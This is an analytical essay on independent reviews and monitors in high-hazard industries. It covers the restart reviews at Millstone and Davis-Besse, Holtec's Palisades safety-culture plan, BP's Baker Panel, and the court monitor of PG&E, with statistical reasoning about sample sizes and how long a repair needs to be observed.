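| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

We can use the same formula to estimate how common a fault could still be when the reviewer finds none. The 95% upper bound is the fault rate p at which a sample of n components would be clean only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For a sample of 60, the bound is about 5% (more precisely, 4.9%). In a plant with 10,000 components, a clean sample of 60 is therefore compatible with nearly 500 faulty ones. Lowering the bound to 1% would take a sample of about 300.

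All of this assumes that the picks are random. If managers know which components are sound and hand over 60 of those, the reviewer will find no faults whether the true share is 1% or 50%, so a clean result can't distinguish between the two. The bound can also fail without any cheating. Suppose managers offer the equipment with the tidiest paperwork, and faults are a fifth as common there as in the rest of the plant. A clean sample of 60 still gives a bound of 5% for that equipment, but the bound for the rest of the plant is 25%. Much the same happens if managers learn of a random sample early and repair the chosen components before the reviewer arrives, which is why it mattered that the public draw at Millstone came so late.

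The sample at Millstone was small by this standard. If the 15 systems had been chosen at random from the 88, finding no serious faults in them would still have been compatible with serious faults in as many as 14 of the rest. Only 11 of the 15 were in fact drawn at random, and they were drawn as two groups out of nine, so the draw amounted to two picks rather than 11. If six of the nine groups had contained a serious fault, the draw would still have missed all six about 8% of the time.

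The NRC had reasons to be more confident than that. Its staff had chosen risky systems with long histories of modification for the sample. Faults should be more common in such systems, though there is no formula for calculating how much more common. The two broader checks also covered many systems outside the sample. Callan accepted that the unchecked systems probably had similar minor faults, but expected them to have little effect on safety.

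By May 1998 Sargent & Lundy had found 14 Level 3 faults in its 15 systems and four elsewhere. If the other 73 systems had such faults at the same rate as those 15, they would have had roughly 70.

NRC inspectors provided a better test by examining a system that Sargent & Lundy hadn't reviewed. They inspected the charging system, which can pump water into the reactor, a month after the company had finished its search. In fewer than 1,800 hours, six inspectors found nine violations that the NRC considered equivalent to Level 3. This shows that the company had missed more than Sargent & Lundy's figures suggested. The charging system wasn't necessarily nine times worse than the average system in the sample, because inspectors count differently from engineers doing a design review, and several of the nine violations concerned procedures.

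One of the nine concerned air trapped in pipes, which might have stopped the charging and safety injection pumps from working. The company later convinced the NRC that the pumps would have worked anyway. The company still sent six people to look for similar problems in about 25 systems, and in eight weeks they found 12 that it had to resolve before restart. The NRC considered this search equivalent to widening the outside review, but the company's own staff did the work.

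### Little Harbor and the workers' concerns

A second order, on 24 October 1996, dealt with the treatment of workers. The NRC (1996) had done its own review and blamed the work environment and failures by managers. The order required the company to write a plan for handling safety concerns and preventing retaliation, and to hire outsiders to oversee it. The outsiders had to audit the handling of concerns and the investigations into discrimination complaints, and survey employees. The company could not hire anyone who had worked directly on anything at Millstone before, and the outsiders had to report their findings to the company and the NRC at the same time.

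The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants, and the NRC approved it. Little Harbor's staff interviewed and surveyed workers and examined individual cases. The firm published the criteria it would apply, which covered workers' willingness to raise concerns, how well managers and the company's concerns programme dealt with those concerns, and whether managers could recognise and correct retaliation. According to an NRC transcript, Little Harbor, the company and NRC staff held about a dozen public meetings near the plant between May 1997 and January 1999.

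Sampling is harder here because a frightened worker may not tell an interviewer the truth. Suppose Little Harbor interviewed 60 workers at random and none of them reported retaliation. If everyone was honest, the upper bound on the share of workers who had suffered retaliation would be 5%. If only half of those who had suffered it were willing to say so, the upper bound would be 10%. Case files help because they don't depend on what a worker is willing to say. A reviewer can pick a closed complaint and check whether the investigator spoke to the right people, and whether the person who complained got a bad appraisal soon afterwards.

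In August 1997 managers dismissed two contract workers from the motor-operated valve group after they had raised concerns. Little Harbor criticised the dismissals, and the company set up a board of executives to review proposed punishments before they took effect. In the spring of 1998, shortly before Unit 3 was due to restart, a planning document surfaced in which managers had written "isolate cynics". They may have meant people who were obstructing the reforms, but a worker thinking about reporting a fault could easily have taken the phrase as a threat. A local group petitioned the NRC about the document, and the commissioners told staff to look into it.

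Despite the episode, the commissioners agreed on 19 May 1998 that the company had improved enough for Unit 3 to restart. According to the NRC (1999), one of their conditions was that Little Harbor continue its oversight. This was sensible, because managers have a stronger reason to treat workers well before a reactor is allowed to restart than afterwards.

Little Harbor then reduced its role, which tested whether the company could manage without it. Diaz (1999), in *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010*, supported ending the order because the company had maintained its performance for seven months with minimal involvement from the consultants. The commissioners approved ending the order in March 1999. Little Harbor and NRC inspectors kept checking afterward, and by the time of a public meeting the following year, the NRC had just finished its third inspection of the subject in less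 than a year.

### The restarts, the cost and what the reviewers missed

Unit 3 restarted on 30 June 1998 after being shut down for 27 months, and Unit 2 restarted in May 1999 after more than three years. The company closed Unit 1 in 1998 for economic reasons without restarting it, so that unit never had the outside technical review.

The NRC fined Northeast Utilities $2.1 million, a record at the time. The Union of Concerned Scientists reported that the repairs and the lost income from the idle reactors nearly bankrupted the company. The two technical reviews took about 383,500 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, they would have cost about $38 million, which is a lot for a review but probably much less than the shutdown cost. Some of that $38 million came from the safeguards. Callan admitted that the communication rules made exchanging technical information slow and inefficient, because the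 reviewers often had to write again to explain their requests.

The reviewers found problems that managers had missed, but none would have stopped a safety system from working. The company had found most of the serious problems itself. It might have searched less thoroughly if it hadn't known that outsiders would check, but there's no way to measure this.

The results at Unit 2 are some evidence against the residents' fear that a reviewer paid by the company would be lenient. Parsons examined 11 of 63 systems and reported 75 Level 3 faults, more than three times as many as Sargent & Lundy. Travers attributed this partly to the reactor's age, because its licence documents were vaguer and Parsons usually chose the stricter reading. About 20 of the faults were in areas the company had already marked as problematic and was still examining. The company and Parsons took two disputes about the licence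 to the NRC, which decided both times that Parsons had been too strict.

The company had to correct Level 3 departures from the design before restart, but it could leave most of the less serious Level 4 errors until later. In March 1999, while waiting for permission to restart Unit 2, it moved its deadline for the remaining repairs there from about June 2000 to the end of 2001. It argued that its staff should concentrate on running the plant safely, and Travers still recommended restart.

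Sargent & Lundy's worst miss involved a repair. The company had found that the pumps in one of Unit 3's emergency spray systems might not get enough water pressure at their inlets after an accident. To reduce the flow, it fitted a plate with a narrow opening just upstream of a flexible pipe joint. It knew this arrangement was unusual, so it had Westinghouse, the reactor's manufacturer, analyse it. Sargent & Lundy, which was reviewing the spray system as one of its 15 systems, relied on Westinghouse's analysis and raised no objection.

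When the company tested the pumps, the metal liners inside the joints came loose and some broke up. The flow during the test was about 2,700 gallons a minute, but Westinghouse had analysed a flow of 2,200. The company's oversight staff had already warned that the joints might fail. Its test engineers had noticed that the pipes were also shaking from side to side, which the joint manufacturer's limits didn't cover, and had asked for better limits and more sensors. The company replaced the joints with rigid pipe, and the NRC asked Sargent & Lundy to review the new design.

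## Deciding that a problem is fixed: the Davis-Besse nuclear plant

Before the company at Millstone tested its repaired spray system, anyone could have cited three sets of competent engineers in support of closing the item, but the test showed that the repair had failed.

The decision to close a problem is separate from the review, and often someone other than the reviewer makes it. That decision can be wrong even when the review was honest. A reviewer may report that a repair looks sound so far, and a manager with a restart date to meet may then record the problem as solved.

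### Three tests for closing a finding

An authority can apply three tests to a repair:

- **Completed:** the company has done what it promised.
- **Verified:** somebody who didn't do the work has checked it.
- **Effective:** the problem has stayed away long enough to show that the repair works.

At Davis-Besse, a reactor on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie, one routine fix could pass the first two tests but fail the third. From 1999, rust and boric acid kept clogging the filters of radiation monitors near the reactor. The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, so the deposits suggested a leak. Staff replaced the filters, and anyone could have confirmed that the new ones were in place. But the leak continued, and by late 2001 staff were changing filters about every other day.

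How long to watch a repair depends on how often the fault used to appear. Suppose it appeared at random, λ times a year on average. If the repair did nothing, the chance of seeing no fault for t years is

e^(−λt)

For a fault that appeared once every two years (λ = 0.5), a useless repair would look successful this often:

| Time without a fault | Chance of this if the repair did nothing |
|---|---|
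| 3 months | 88% |
| 6 months | 78% |
| 1 year | 61% |
| 5 years | 8% |

Bringing the chance down to 5% would take six years. The NRC normally watches a restarted plant for an extra quarter or two. That is long enough for a fault that recurs every few weeks, but far too short for corrosion or a weak safety culture, which can take years to cause visible damage. Inspectors can shorten the wait by tracking an earlier sign of trouble, such as how quickly filters clog, but they have to choose the right one.

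### The corroded reactor head and the delayed shutdown

A reactor vessel has a steel lid, called the head. Tubes called nozzles connect it to the control rods' drive mechanisms. In 2001, after other plants had found dangerous cracks in their nozzles, the NRC asked operators about theirs. FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to delay inspecting its nozzles until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002. NRC staff prepared an order to shut the plant by 31 December 2001, but then accepted 16 February 2002 as a compromise, according to NIRS's *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, an account critical of the NRC.

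In early March, FENOC told the NRC that it had found a large cavity in the head beside one of the nozzles (NRC inspection letter, 2002). Leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. Ideastream's *davis besse documentary* (2002) reported that staff had used crowbars to break deposits off the head.

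On 30 December 2002, the NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, issued a report on the delay. According to ENR, a construction-industry magazine, the Inspector General found that NRC staff had let FENOC put off the inspection for about six weeks, largely because they worried about the cost of a shutdown to the company.

The commissioners rejected most of the report. Meserve (2003), the chairman, replied for all five commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He accepted one of the report's five findings in part and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The NRC released his letter to the press with a point-by-point rebuttal in its *Notice to Editors* (2003).

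The commissioners had some grounds for complaint. The acid had been corroding the head for years, so a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed nearly the same hole. NRC staff had also relied on false statements from FENOC about its earlier inspections of the head. The company agreed to pay $28 million over those statements in a 2006 settlement with prosecutors.

But the NRC staff had been ready to order a shutdown, and then agreed to a date about halfway between the one they wanted and the one the company wanted. That looks like bargaining, although the staff supported the date with an estimate of the risk. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that estimate flawed and criticised the NRC for having no specific guidance on when to shut a plant down.

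An outside reviewer would probably have made little difference to this decision. A good one might have told the NRC in late 2001 that the nozzles needed inspecting at once, but NRC staff had already drafted an order on that basis. Outside reviewers can give a regulator better evidence, but they can't make it act on that evidence.

### Who could decide what

The NRC was firmer once the plant had shut. In a letter of 13 March 2002, it confirmed FENOC's agreement that Davis-Besse would not restart without NRC approval, according to the official notice in the Federal Register (2004). At the end of April it put the plant under Manual Chapter 0350, its procedure for troubled plants that have shut down. Several bodies then had a part in the restart:

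| Body | What it could do | What it couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Restart Overview Panel, outside experts brought in by FENOC | Question managers and advise the company on whether the plant was ready | Close an NRC finding or authorise restart |
| FENOC's managers | Choose the repairs and ask for permission to restart | Restart without that permission |
| NRC oversight panel, made up of agency officials | Manage the Restart Checklist and recommend restart | Make the final decision |
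| NRC regional administrator | Lift the restriction on restart, in consultation with senior colleagues | Delegate the decision to the company or its experts |
| Residents and campaign groups | Question both sides in public and file petitions | Vote on restart or add to the checklist |

Slides that Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station (2003) prepared for a meeting with the NRC show that the Restart Overview Panel was part of the company's own return-to-service plan. The plan had seven parts, covering the reactor head, other equipment, programmes, tests and management. The panel's experts could embarrass managers who ignored them, but the company could overrule them, and the NRC didn't have to accept their opinion that a repair was finished.

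The agency's panel, led by Jack Grobe, a senior official from the NRC's regional office, had much better evidence because it could send in inspectors. According to an NRC newsletter, one inspection examined the work that FENOC planned to put off until after restart. This was useful because a company can shorten a restart list by postponing awkward items as well as by fixing them.

The checklist, first issued in August 2002, also covered the causes of the failure. FENOC wrote separate analyses of its quality assurance, operations, engineering and corporate management. It also evaluated its Nuclear Safety Review Board, a standing group that was supposed to oversee safety and was in place while the reactor head corroded. The NRC documented its review of the additional analyses in July 2003, 16 months after the discovery. According to the Federal Register, it judged that together they were thorough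 enough to support the management fixes.

FENOC had also promised an outside evaluation of the plant's safety culture. The consulting firm Performance, Safety, and Health Associates wrote its *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003) in April of that year. Safety culture was still an open issue in late December, when FENOC came to a public meeting to explain what it was doing about it, operators' performance, and workers' willingness to raise concerns (NRC, *0350 Oversight Panel for 2003*, 2003).

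The panel met in public near the plant about once a month, with some evening sessions at Oak Harbor High School. By February 2004 the NRC had held more than 70 public meetings and over 50 briefings for officials, and had received several thousand letters and emails. Residents could hear FENOC answer questions directly and come back a month later to hear whether the answers had changed, though the decision remained with the NRC.

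Some campaign groups petitioned for an independent third party to review everything to do with the reactor head. The NRC (2002) refused in October, because its own panel was already doing the work and its own task force was examining the agency's mistakes. The refusal was reasonable as far as the repairs were concerned, since a second inspection of them might have added little. But it didn't resolve concerns about the regulator, because people who doubted the NRC's judgement had no reason to be reassured by another group of NRC officials. The Inspector General and GAO did examine the agency from outside its line management, but neither had any say over the restart.

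### The restart and the March 2004 order

By early 2004, FENOC had replaced the head and completed enough of the checklist to ask for a decision. NRC inspectors had verified much of the work, but they couldn't yet apply the third test to one of the most important repairs, the programme the plant's staff use to report and correct problems. In a report of 5 March, the NRC (2004) concluded that the company's planned improvements should deal with the weaknesses if it carried them out properly. Many were still too new for inspectors to judge whether they worked.

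Three days later, two years after the discovery of the hole, the NRC lifted the restriction on restart. Some questions about a plant's management can be answered only while the plant is running. If the NRC had required years of good operation before restart, the plant could never have restarted. So the NRC closed the checklist and used other means to keep open the question of whether the improvements would last.

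In *Recommendation for NRC to Approve Restart of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, Grobe and his panel advised the agency to approve restart and, separately, to order outside assessments every year for five years. The NRC approved restart and issued the order in the same letter, *EA-03-214*. FENOC also had to shut the plant down partway through the next fuel cycle to inspect key parts that contain the reactor's cooling water.

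The order, as the NRC wrote it, required FENOC to hire outside organisations to assess four subjects:

- how well the operators ran the plant;
- safety culture, including whether workers felt free to raise concerns;
- whether the corrective-action programme worked;
- the effectiveness of the engineering programmes.

Ninety days before each assessment, FENOC had to tell the NRC's regional administrator who would do it, what qualifications they had and how much they would examine. It had to submit the results within 45 days after the assessment ended. The first round was due by the end of 2004.

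This gave FENOC more freedom than the company at Millstone had, because the order required FENOC only to notify the NRC of its choice of reviewers, while at Millstone the NRC had to approve them. Ninety days was long enough for the NRC to object to a weak team or a narrow plan, and the agency had other powers if FENOC ignored it. The 45 days also gave FENOC time to read the results and prepare its response before the NRC saw either document. The order didn't require the assessors to send their drafts to the company and the NRC at the same time.

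### What the yearly assessments did

The NRC began receiving the plans in the summer of 2004. Its list of correspondence includes a revised plan for operations and a resubmitted one for corrective action. FENOC's engineering plan was dated 12 July, 90 days before the assessors began work on 10 October. They finished on 22 October and wrote a 56-page report. FENOC sent the report, along with its own commitments, to the NRC as FENOC's *Confirmatory Order Independent Assessment*.

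Among other things, the assessors wanted the plant to improve its use of self-assessment, in which departments examine their own work. FENOC promised to evaluate possible improvements "for inclusion" when it next revised the relevant procedure, and set a deadline of 31 March 2005. It could have kept this promise by considering the improvements and rejecting all of them. An inspector who checked only whether FENOC had met the deadline would not have learned whether engineers had become better at finding their own mistakes.

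The main defence against this was repeating the assessments every year. A team that returned in 2005 could check whether the previous year's weak areas had changed. From 2004 to 2009, the NRC reviewed 20 of these assessments, covering four subjects a year for five years, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC also checked the assessors' credentials and carried out its own inspections, with particular attention to safety culture. A few years later, BP accepted a similar five-year follow-up at its American refineries.

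The order ended in 2009 because its terms set a five-year period rather than a standard the plant had to reach. At Millstone, by contrast, the commissioners ended the order on workers' concerns after deciding that the company had kept up its performance. With a fixed period, nobody can end the assessments early because the company is impatient or the latest report is good. But the assessments also stop on schedule if the last one is bad, unless the regulator issues a new order.

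The assessments didn't cover everything that went wrong in those years. In 2005 FENOC agreed to another order, the NRC's *EA-04-224*, which required it to train contract workers at its nuclear plants on raising safety concerns. The same year, the NRC fined the company $5.45 million for violations connected with the damaged head.

In 2007, the cause of the damage came into dispute again. Exponent, an outside engineering consultancy, had written a report to support FENOC's insurance claim. It concluded that the hole had grown much faster than FENOC's own cause analysis had found. If Exponent was right, the staff had had less time to notice the damage, and some of the management changes might have addressed the wrong cause. The NRC demanded an explanation in a notice that referred to the 2004 order. FENOC stood by its original analysis, and the NRC then issued another order. Exponent's conclusion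 suited the insurance claim, but the NRC had allowed the plant to restart partly on the basis of a different one.

The best test of the repair came in March 2010, soon after the yearly assessments had ended. During a refuelling shutdown, FENOC found cracks in the nozzles of the replacement head, which it had bought from an unfinished plant in Michigan. It repaired 24 of the 69 nozzles before restarting. The original defect had come back, but this time the company found it before acid had eaten a hole in the steel. The outside assessors may deserve some credit, but the NRC had also imposed stricter inspections of reactor heads across the industry after 2002, and those alone might have been enough to catch the cracks in time.

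### Procedure 95003 and the letter to Palisades

In 2006, partly because of Davis-Besse, the NRC gave safety culture a larger place in its routine oversight. Its strictest inspection for plants still allowed to run, Procedure 95003, applies when performance is seriously and widely degraded. The company commissions a third party to assess its safety culture, and NRC staff evaluate the assessment, as happens at a shut-down plant.

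The NRC's manual distinguishes third-party assessments from independent ones. Independent assessors can work for the same company, at head office or another plant, as long as they have no responsibility for the area under review. Third-party assessors must come from outside the company.

That distinction matters at Palisades, a reactor in Michigan that closed in 2022 and that its owner, Holtec International, wants to restart. Inspectors visited between July and September 2026 under a narrower procedure for following up concerns about the work environment. They found no violations, and most staff felt free to raise safety concerns. But employees in two departments, supply chain and quality assurance, were hesitant to use all the available channels because they feared retaliation. NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), a letter sent to Holtec on 13 October, calls this a "chilled work environment".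 Managers already had information that could have alerted them, but their response to it hadn't worked.

Quality assurance staff check other people's work, so if they keep quiet, faults elsewhere can go unreported. The NRC was partly reassured by other safeguards, such as supervision and independent verification of work, and said it remained confident that the problem wouldn't adversely affect the restart.

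The letter asks for an evaluation by "an independent organization" with experience of such assessments. Holtec had 30 days to send a plan explaining how the evaluators would be independent of the affected organisations, how the company would look for the same problem in other departments, and how it would measure whether its corrective actions worked. These are good questions, and the last is the third test of closure, but the letter only requests answers and doesn't make restart depend on them.

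Holtec replied with a plan in November. According to Michigan Public's *Palisades submits plan to encourage workers to report safety concerns* (2026), Holtec had already held town hall meetings, put up posters and sent out messages from senior staff. It had also created an assessment team whose members would be independent of the affected departments and of the decisions under review. Site staff could supply records but couldn't choose the interviewees, sit in on confidential interviews or alter the findings.

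The interview rules are strong and would have prevented several of the ways managers can steer a reviewer. The promise about the team's members is weaker, because a Holtec employee from another site could be independent of both departments and of the decisions. The quoted wording therefore doesn't guarantee an outside organisation of the kind the NRC asked for. The NRC should settle this with Holtec before relying on the results.

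Holtec does have outsiders in another role, on a Nuclear Safety Review Board it announced in July. The board consists of three experienced nuclear executives and is led by a former chief executive of the Canadian operator Bruce Power (Holtec International, *Palisades' Safety Leadership Team Established in Preparation for the Plant's Restart*, 2026). The members may be excellent, but FENOC had a board with the same name and purpose before 2002.

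Palisades has also had similar trouble before. In 2014, when Entergy owned the plant, the NRC was following up on a third-party report that had found a lack of accountability at every level. Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulators flag concerns over safety culture among security officers at Palisades* (2014) reported that safety culture had improved in some areas, but that 29 security officers told the NRC they were afraid to raise concerns. The current problem involves a different owner and different departments, so this doesn't prove that an old repair failed. But it gives the new team good reason to interview people well beyond supply chain and quality assurance.

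The team plans to interview workers in December, report in January and talk to workers again in February. A source close to Holtec told The National that the company hoped to have the plant running by March 2027 (*Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings*, 2026). By the February interviews, workers would have had about a month after the report to see how managers treat somebody who raises a concern. The NRC could reasonably ask for another round of interviews a year after restart, when the answers would be more informative.

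## Review panels without the power to stop operations: BP, PG&E and TEPCO

The reactors at Millstone and Davis-Besse stayed shut until the NRC was satisfied with the repairs. Most companies keep operating during an outside review. BP's refineries kept running while a panel led by a former US secretary of state examined them, and PG&E kept its power lines live while a former federal judge inspected them for a court. TEPCO, the Tokyo electricity company that owns the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi plant, had a monitoring committee chaired by a former head of the NRC, which had no say over when the company's reactors could run.

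### The Baker Panel at BP

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates such accidents but can only make recommendations. That August, while still investigating, it issued its first urgent recommendation, which called on BP to convene independent experts to examine the management, culture and corporate oversight of safety at its refineries.

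BP agreed the same day and in October named 11 members, with James Baker as chairman. They included a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, a trade union's refinery safety specialist, a former CSB board member and Nancy Leveson, an expert on system safety at MIT. BP paid for the panel. In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, Merritt thanked the company for the money and called the panel's work thorough, independent and credible.

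The panel's terms of reference covered BP's five American refineries and barred it from assigning blame for past events or duplicating the CSB's search for the causes of the explosion. The panel chose to concentrate on process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions) rather than personal safety (preventing accidents such as falls and car crashes).

The Baker Panel, formally the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), reported that its members visited every refinery and held a public meeting near each one. The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people, about half of them hourly workers. No lawyer or other representative of BP or the union sat in on the hourly workers' interviews, though BP's lawyers attended those with senior managers. The staff chose most of the hourly workers from lists that BP and the union had compiled together, but at Cherry Point,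 which had no union, BP compiled the list alone.

Engineering consultants spent two weeks at each of four refineries. They sampled the safety systems rather than trying to list every fault, and moved on to another area once they had found a weakness in one. At Whiting, in Indiana, they found a serious fault in a tower where seven of eight rupture discs had too much pressure behind them. A rupture disc is a thin plate, in this case mounted in front of a relief valve, that bursts when the pressure difference between its two sides gets too high. Pressure trapped behind the disc means the tower has to reach a higher pressure before the disc bursts. Operators had recorded the excess pressure every quarter for two years. BP corrected it quickly once the consultants pointed it out.

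At Texas City, the site of the explosion, the panel relied largely on an audit of the refinery by a firm BP had already hired under a settlement with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency. BP asked the panel to use that audit to avoid disrupting the site twice. The panel agreed on condition that the auditors had full access and that the panel's own consultants could watch them and do extra work.

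The panel also wrote an anonymous survey of 65 statements about process safety, which 7,451 of 10,298 employees and contractors answered. It decided that managers should pay particular attention wherever more than 25% of the answers were negative, a stricter standard than companies tend to use for staff surveys. The questionnaire was new, so the panel could compare BP's refineries with each other, but not with other companies' refineries or with BP's past.

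BP handed over most of the 340,000 pages that the panel and its staff read. It withheld privileged documents, some sensitive ones and most records about individuals, including performance contracts. It did provide examples or spoken summaries of some of these. Nobody ran a full search of the company's email. The panel thought BP had acted in good faith, but couldn't determine whether BP had ever deliberately held back safety spending to save money. I would look for the answer in emails and managers' performance targets.

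The panel also found that BP had used injury rates to judge process safety, and because those rates were improving, managers believed they had the risk of explosions under control. BP combined figures from different refineries when reporting them to senior managers, which hid poor results at any single refinery. Audits kept finding the same faults, and equipment inspections were overdue. Workers and managers at Texas City, Toledo and Whiting did not trust each other enough to communicate well. BP's board, the panel found, had not made sure that managers ran an effective process-safety system.

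### BP's independent expert and the later accidents

The panel asked BP's board to hire an independent monitor for at least five years, to report to the board each year on the panel's ten recommendations. In May 2007 the board chose L. Duane Wilson, a retired ConocoPhillips executive who had sat on the panel (PI Process Instrumentation, *BP Names Ind. Expert to Review Safety Systems*, 2007). He knew the recommendations well and needed no time to learn the refineries. But he answered to the board, which was responsible for carrying out the recommendations, and he had no power over any refinery.

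In October 2009, more than two years into Wilson's term, OSHA proposed a record $87.4 million in penalties for Texas City. It counted 270 failures to correct hazards that the 2005 settlement had given BP four years to fix. It also found 439 new wilful violations, mostly in the systems that relieve excess pressure. BP disputed the findings, but in 2010 it agreed to pay $50.6 million for the uncorrected hazards, and in 2012 it settled most of the rest for about $13 million. In March 2010 OSHA also proposed about $3 million in penalties for Toledo.

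On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded aboard the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven people died, and the well leaked oil for 87 days. Executives from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss a day of work. The Baker Panel had warned BP three years earlier against relying on such figures for reassurance.

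Critics sometimes cite both events as proof that the panel failed. The penalties are the better evidence, because Texas City was within the panel's scope and the panel had identified overdue repairs and neglected engineering standards there. OSHA's inspectors found the work still unfinished after four years, despite the panel and a resident expert. That counts against BP's follow-up much more than against the panel's diagnosis, which looks accurate in hindsight. It also suggests that annual reports to a board are a weak way to enforce repairs, although we can't know how many more hazards OSHA would have found without them.

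Deepwater Horizon isn't evidence of whether the refinery repairs worked, since BP ran offshore drilling as a separate business that neither the panel nor Wilson had a mandate to examine. But the same board oversaw both businesses, and it had read the panel's findings about injury rates and about information getting lost on its way up the company. The directors could have asked whether the same was true offshore. A narrow review can make it easier for directors to treat a company-wide weakness as a local one.

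A later CSB digest of the case reports that 25 of the agency's 26 recommendations from Texas City had closed successfully. The one still open was addressed to OSHA, so all 12 to BP had closed. One of these took more than nine years. CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2016) reports that the CSB sent it to BP's board in March 2007 and closed it in May 2016, accepting a different solution from the one it had asked for. BP had sold the Texas City refinery three years earlier. By 2016 it had also added directors with process safety experience, and an independent refinery expert was still advising a board committee.

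### PG&E's court-appointed monitor

In September 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, and killed eight people. A jury convicted the company of six felonies in 2016, and the following January a federal court put it on probation for five years and required a monitor. PG&E and federal prosecutors together chose Mark Filip of the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, a former judge and senior Justice Department official, who brought in engineering experts.

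At first Filip had to check PG&E's ethics programme, its general efforts to improve safety and 15 technical requirements for gas. Then the company's power lines started fires that killed more than a hundred people in 2017 and 2018. PG&E later pleaded guilty to manslaughter for 84 of those deaths, in and around the town of Paradise. After the fires, Judge William Alsup, who was supervising the probation, added wildfire prevention to the monitor's work and ordered field inspections. BP's panel had no authority behind it that could widen its scope this way.

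Filip's team began inspecting PG&E's new programme of enhanced tree-cutting in the summer of 2019. More than half the stretches of line they checked did not meet the company's own standard. KQED reported that Filip described hundreds of dangerous trees that contractors had left alone, in a letter to Alsup that soon became public. PG&E rewrote its instructions and retrained the crews. Filip's final report, which is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Request for Critiques* (2021), shows what his team found next:

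| | Autumn 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees checked in areas that had received enhanced work | 25,165 | 11,280 | 32,269 |
| Faults found | 355 | 149 | 154 |
| Trees that met the standard | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| Share of PG&E's enhanced work in the riskiest tenth of areas | 18.6% (whole year) | 6.3% | Over 80% |

A pass rate of 99.5% could still leave a high risk of fire, because PG&E's territory has an enormous number of trees and most of the dangerous areas had received only routine work. Filip estimated that crews had missed about 60,000 trees in 2021. If each missed tree had only a one in 10,000 chance of starting a fire in a given year, PG&E could expect six fires a year from missed trees, and the chance of a year without one would be about 0.2%.

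The last row of the table matters more than the pass rate. PG&E was meeting its state targets, which were set in miles of line, by doing much of the work where the risk was low. The Los Angeles Times' *PG&E didn’t prioritize meaningfully reducing fire risk, monitor says* (2020) reported that in 2019 the company even counted stretches with few or no trees beside them. Filip told the court about this in October 2020. PG&E's new chief risk officer redirected the work at about the same time, and in April 2021 the state regulator put the company under closer supervision because of the same problem. Evidently, a public report can change what a company does without anyone closing it down, though here the new risk officer and the regulator also played a part.

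Repairs to equipment went less well. In 2019 PG&E inspected about 685,000 poles in fire-prone areas and generated far more repair orders than it could handle. By mid-2021 it had more than 500,000 outstanding, at an estimated cost of over $3 billion. One order was for a rotten wooden cross-arm that an inspector had reported in August 2019. The repair was due by February 2020 and was ready to go ahead that April, but nobody did it, and in June 2021 the cross-arm broke and started a small fire. On the same circuit, 886 other orders for faults that commonly start fires were overdue.

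### The power shut-offs and the judge's verdict

After the 2017 fires, Alsup proposed ordering PG&E to switch off lines near uncleared trees before a windstorm. PG&E objected that its customers depended on electricity. Alsup reluctantly decided against the order but kept urging the company to make the shut-offs, and PG&E adopted its own shut-off programme.

In the same court's *Final Comments of District Court upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (2022), Alsup describes what followed. None of PG&E's distribution lines, the smaller lines that serve neighbourhoods, started a fire in the severe windstorms of 2019, although one of its high-voltage transmission lines started a large one. Photographs showed hundreds of trees and branches lying across dead wires. Customers complained bitterly about the blackouts, and PG&E relaxed its shutoff criteria so that more lines stayed on. In 2020 a tree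 fell on a live line in a windstorm and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people.

The mechanism is simple, and the photographs are good evidence that the shut-offs prevented some fires. Comparing two fire seasons can't settle how well they worked, because the winds and the trees were different. The shut-offs also left people without refrigeration, phones and medical equipment for days. Such harm is the main difficulty with the authority to shut down an electricity network, and a judge who ordered a blackout would have been responsible for it.

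PG&E's conduct in the Dixie Fire of July 2021 is harder to excuse. The company learned at dawn that two customers on a remote circuit had lost power. The only other customer was a railway with batteries for its signals, so PG&E could have switched the circuit off without inconveniencing anyone. It left the power on while a worker tried to reach the fault, which took until 4:40 p.m. By then, a tree that had fallen against a live wire had slowly heated up and caught fire. The resulting wildfire became the second-largest in California's history.

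Judge Alsup wrote that the court had tried to rehabilitate PG&E and that he "must acknowledge failure". By his count, the company had started at least 31 wildfires during its probation, which burned nearly 1.5 million acres and 23,956 structures and killed 113 people. He estimated that PG&E was still at least seven years from catching up on its tree work. He blamed its reliance on contractors and what he saw as an ingrained preference for keeping the power on.

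PG&E disagreed with much of this. In PG&E's *Response to Request for a Final Report* (2021), its lawyers credited the company's dialogue with the court for many concrete improvements. KQED's *PG&E Exits Federal Probation Despite What Judge Calls Five-Year 'Crime Spree'* reported that the lawyers also claimed the grid was "fundamentally safer" than in 2017. It also reported that annual spending on trees had risen from $400 million to $1.4 billion. The two accounts could both be true, because PG&E had started so far behind that it could have become safer every year and still have been dangerous in 2022.

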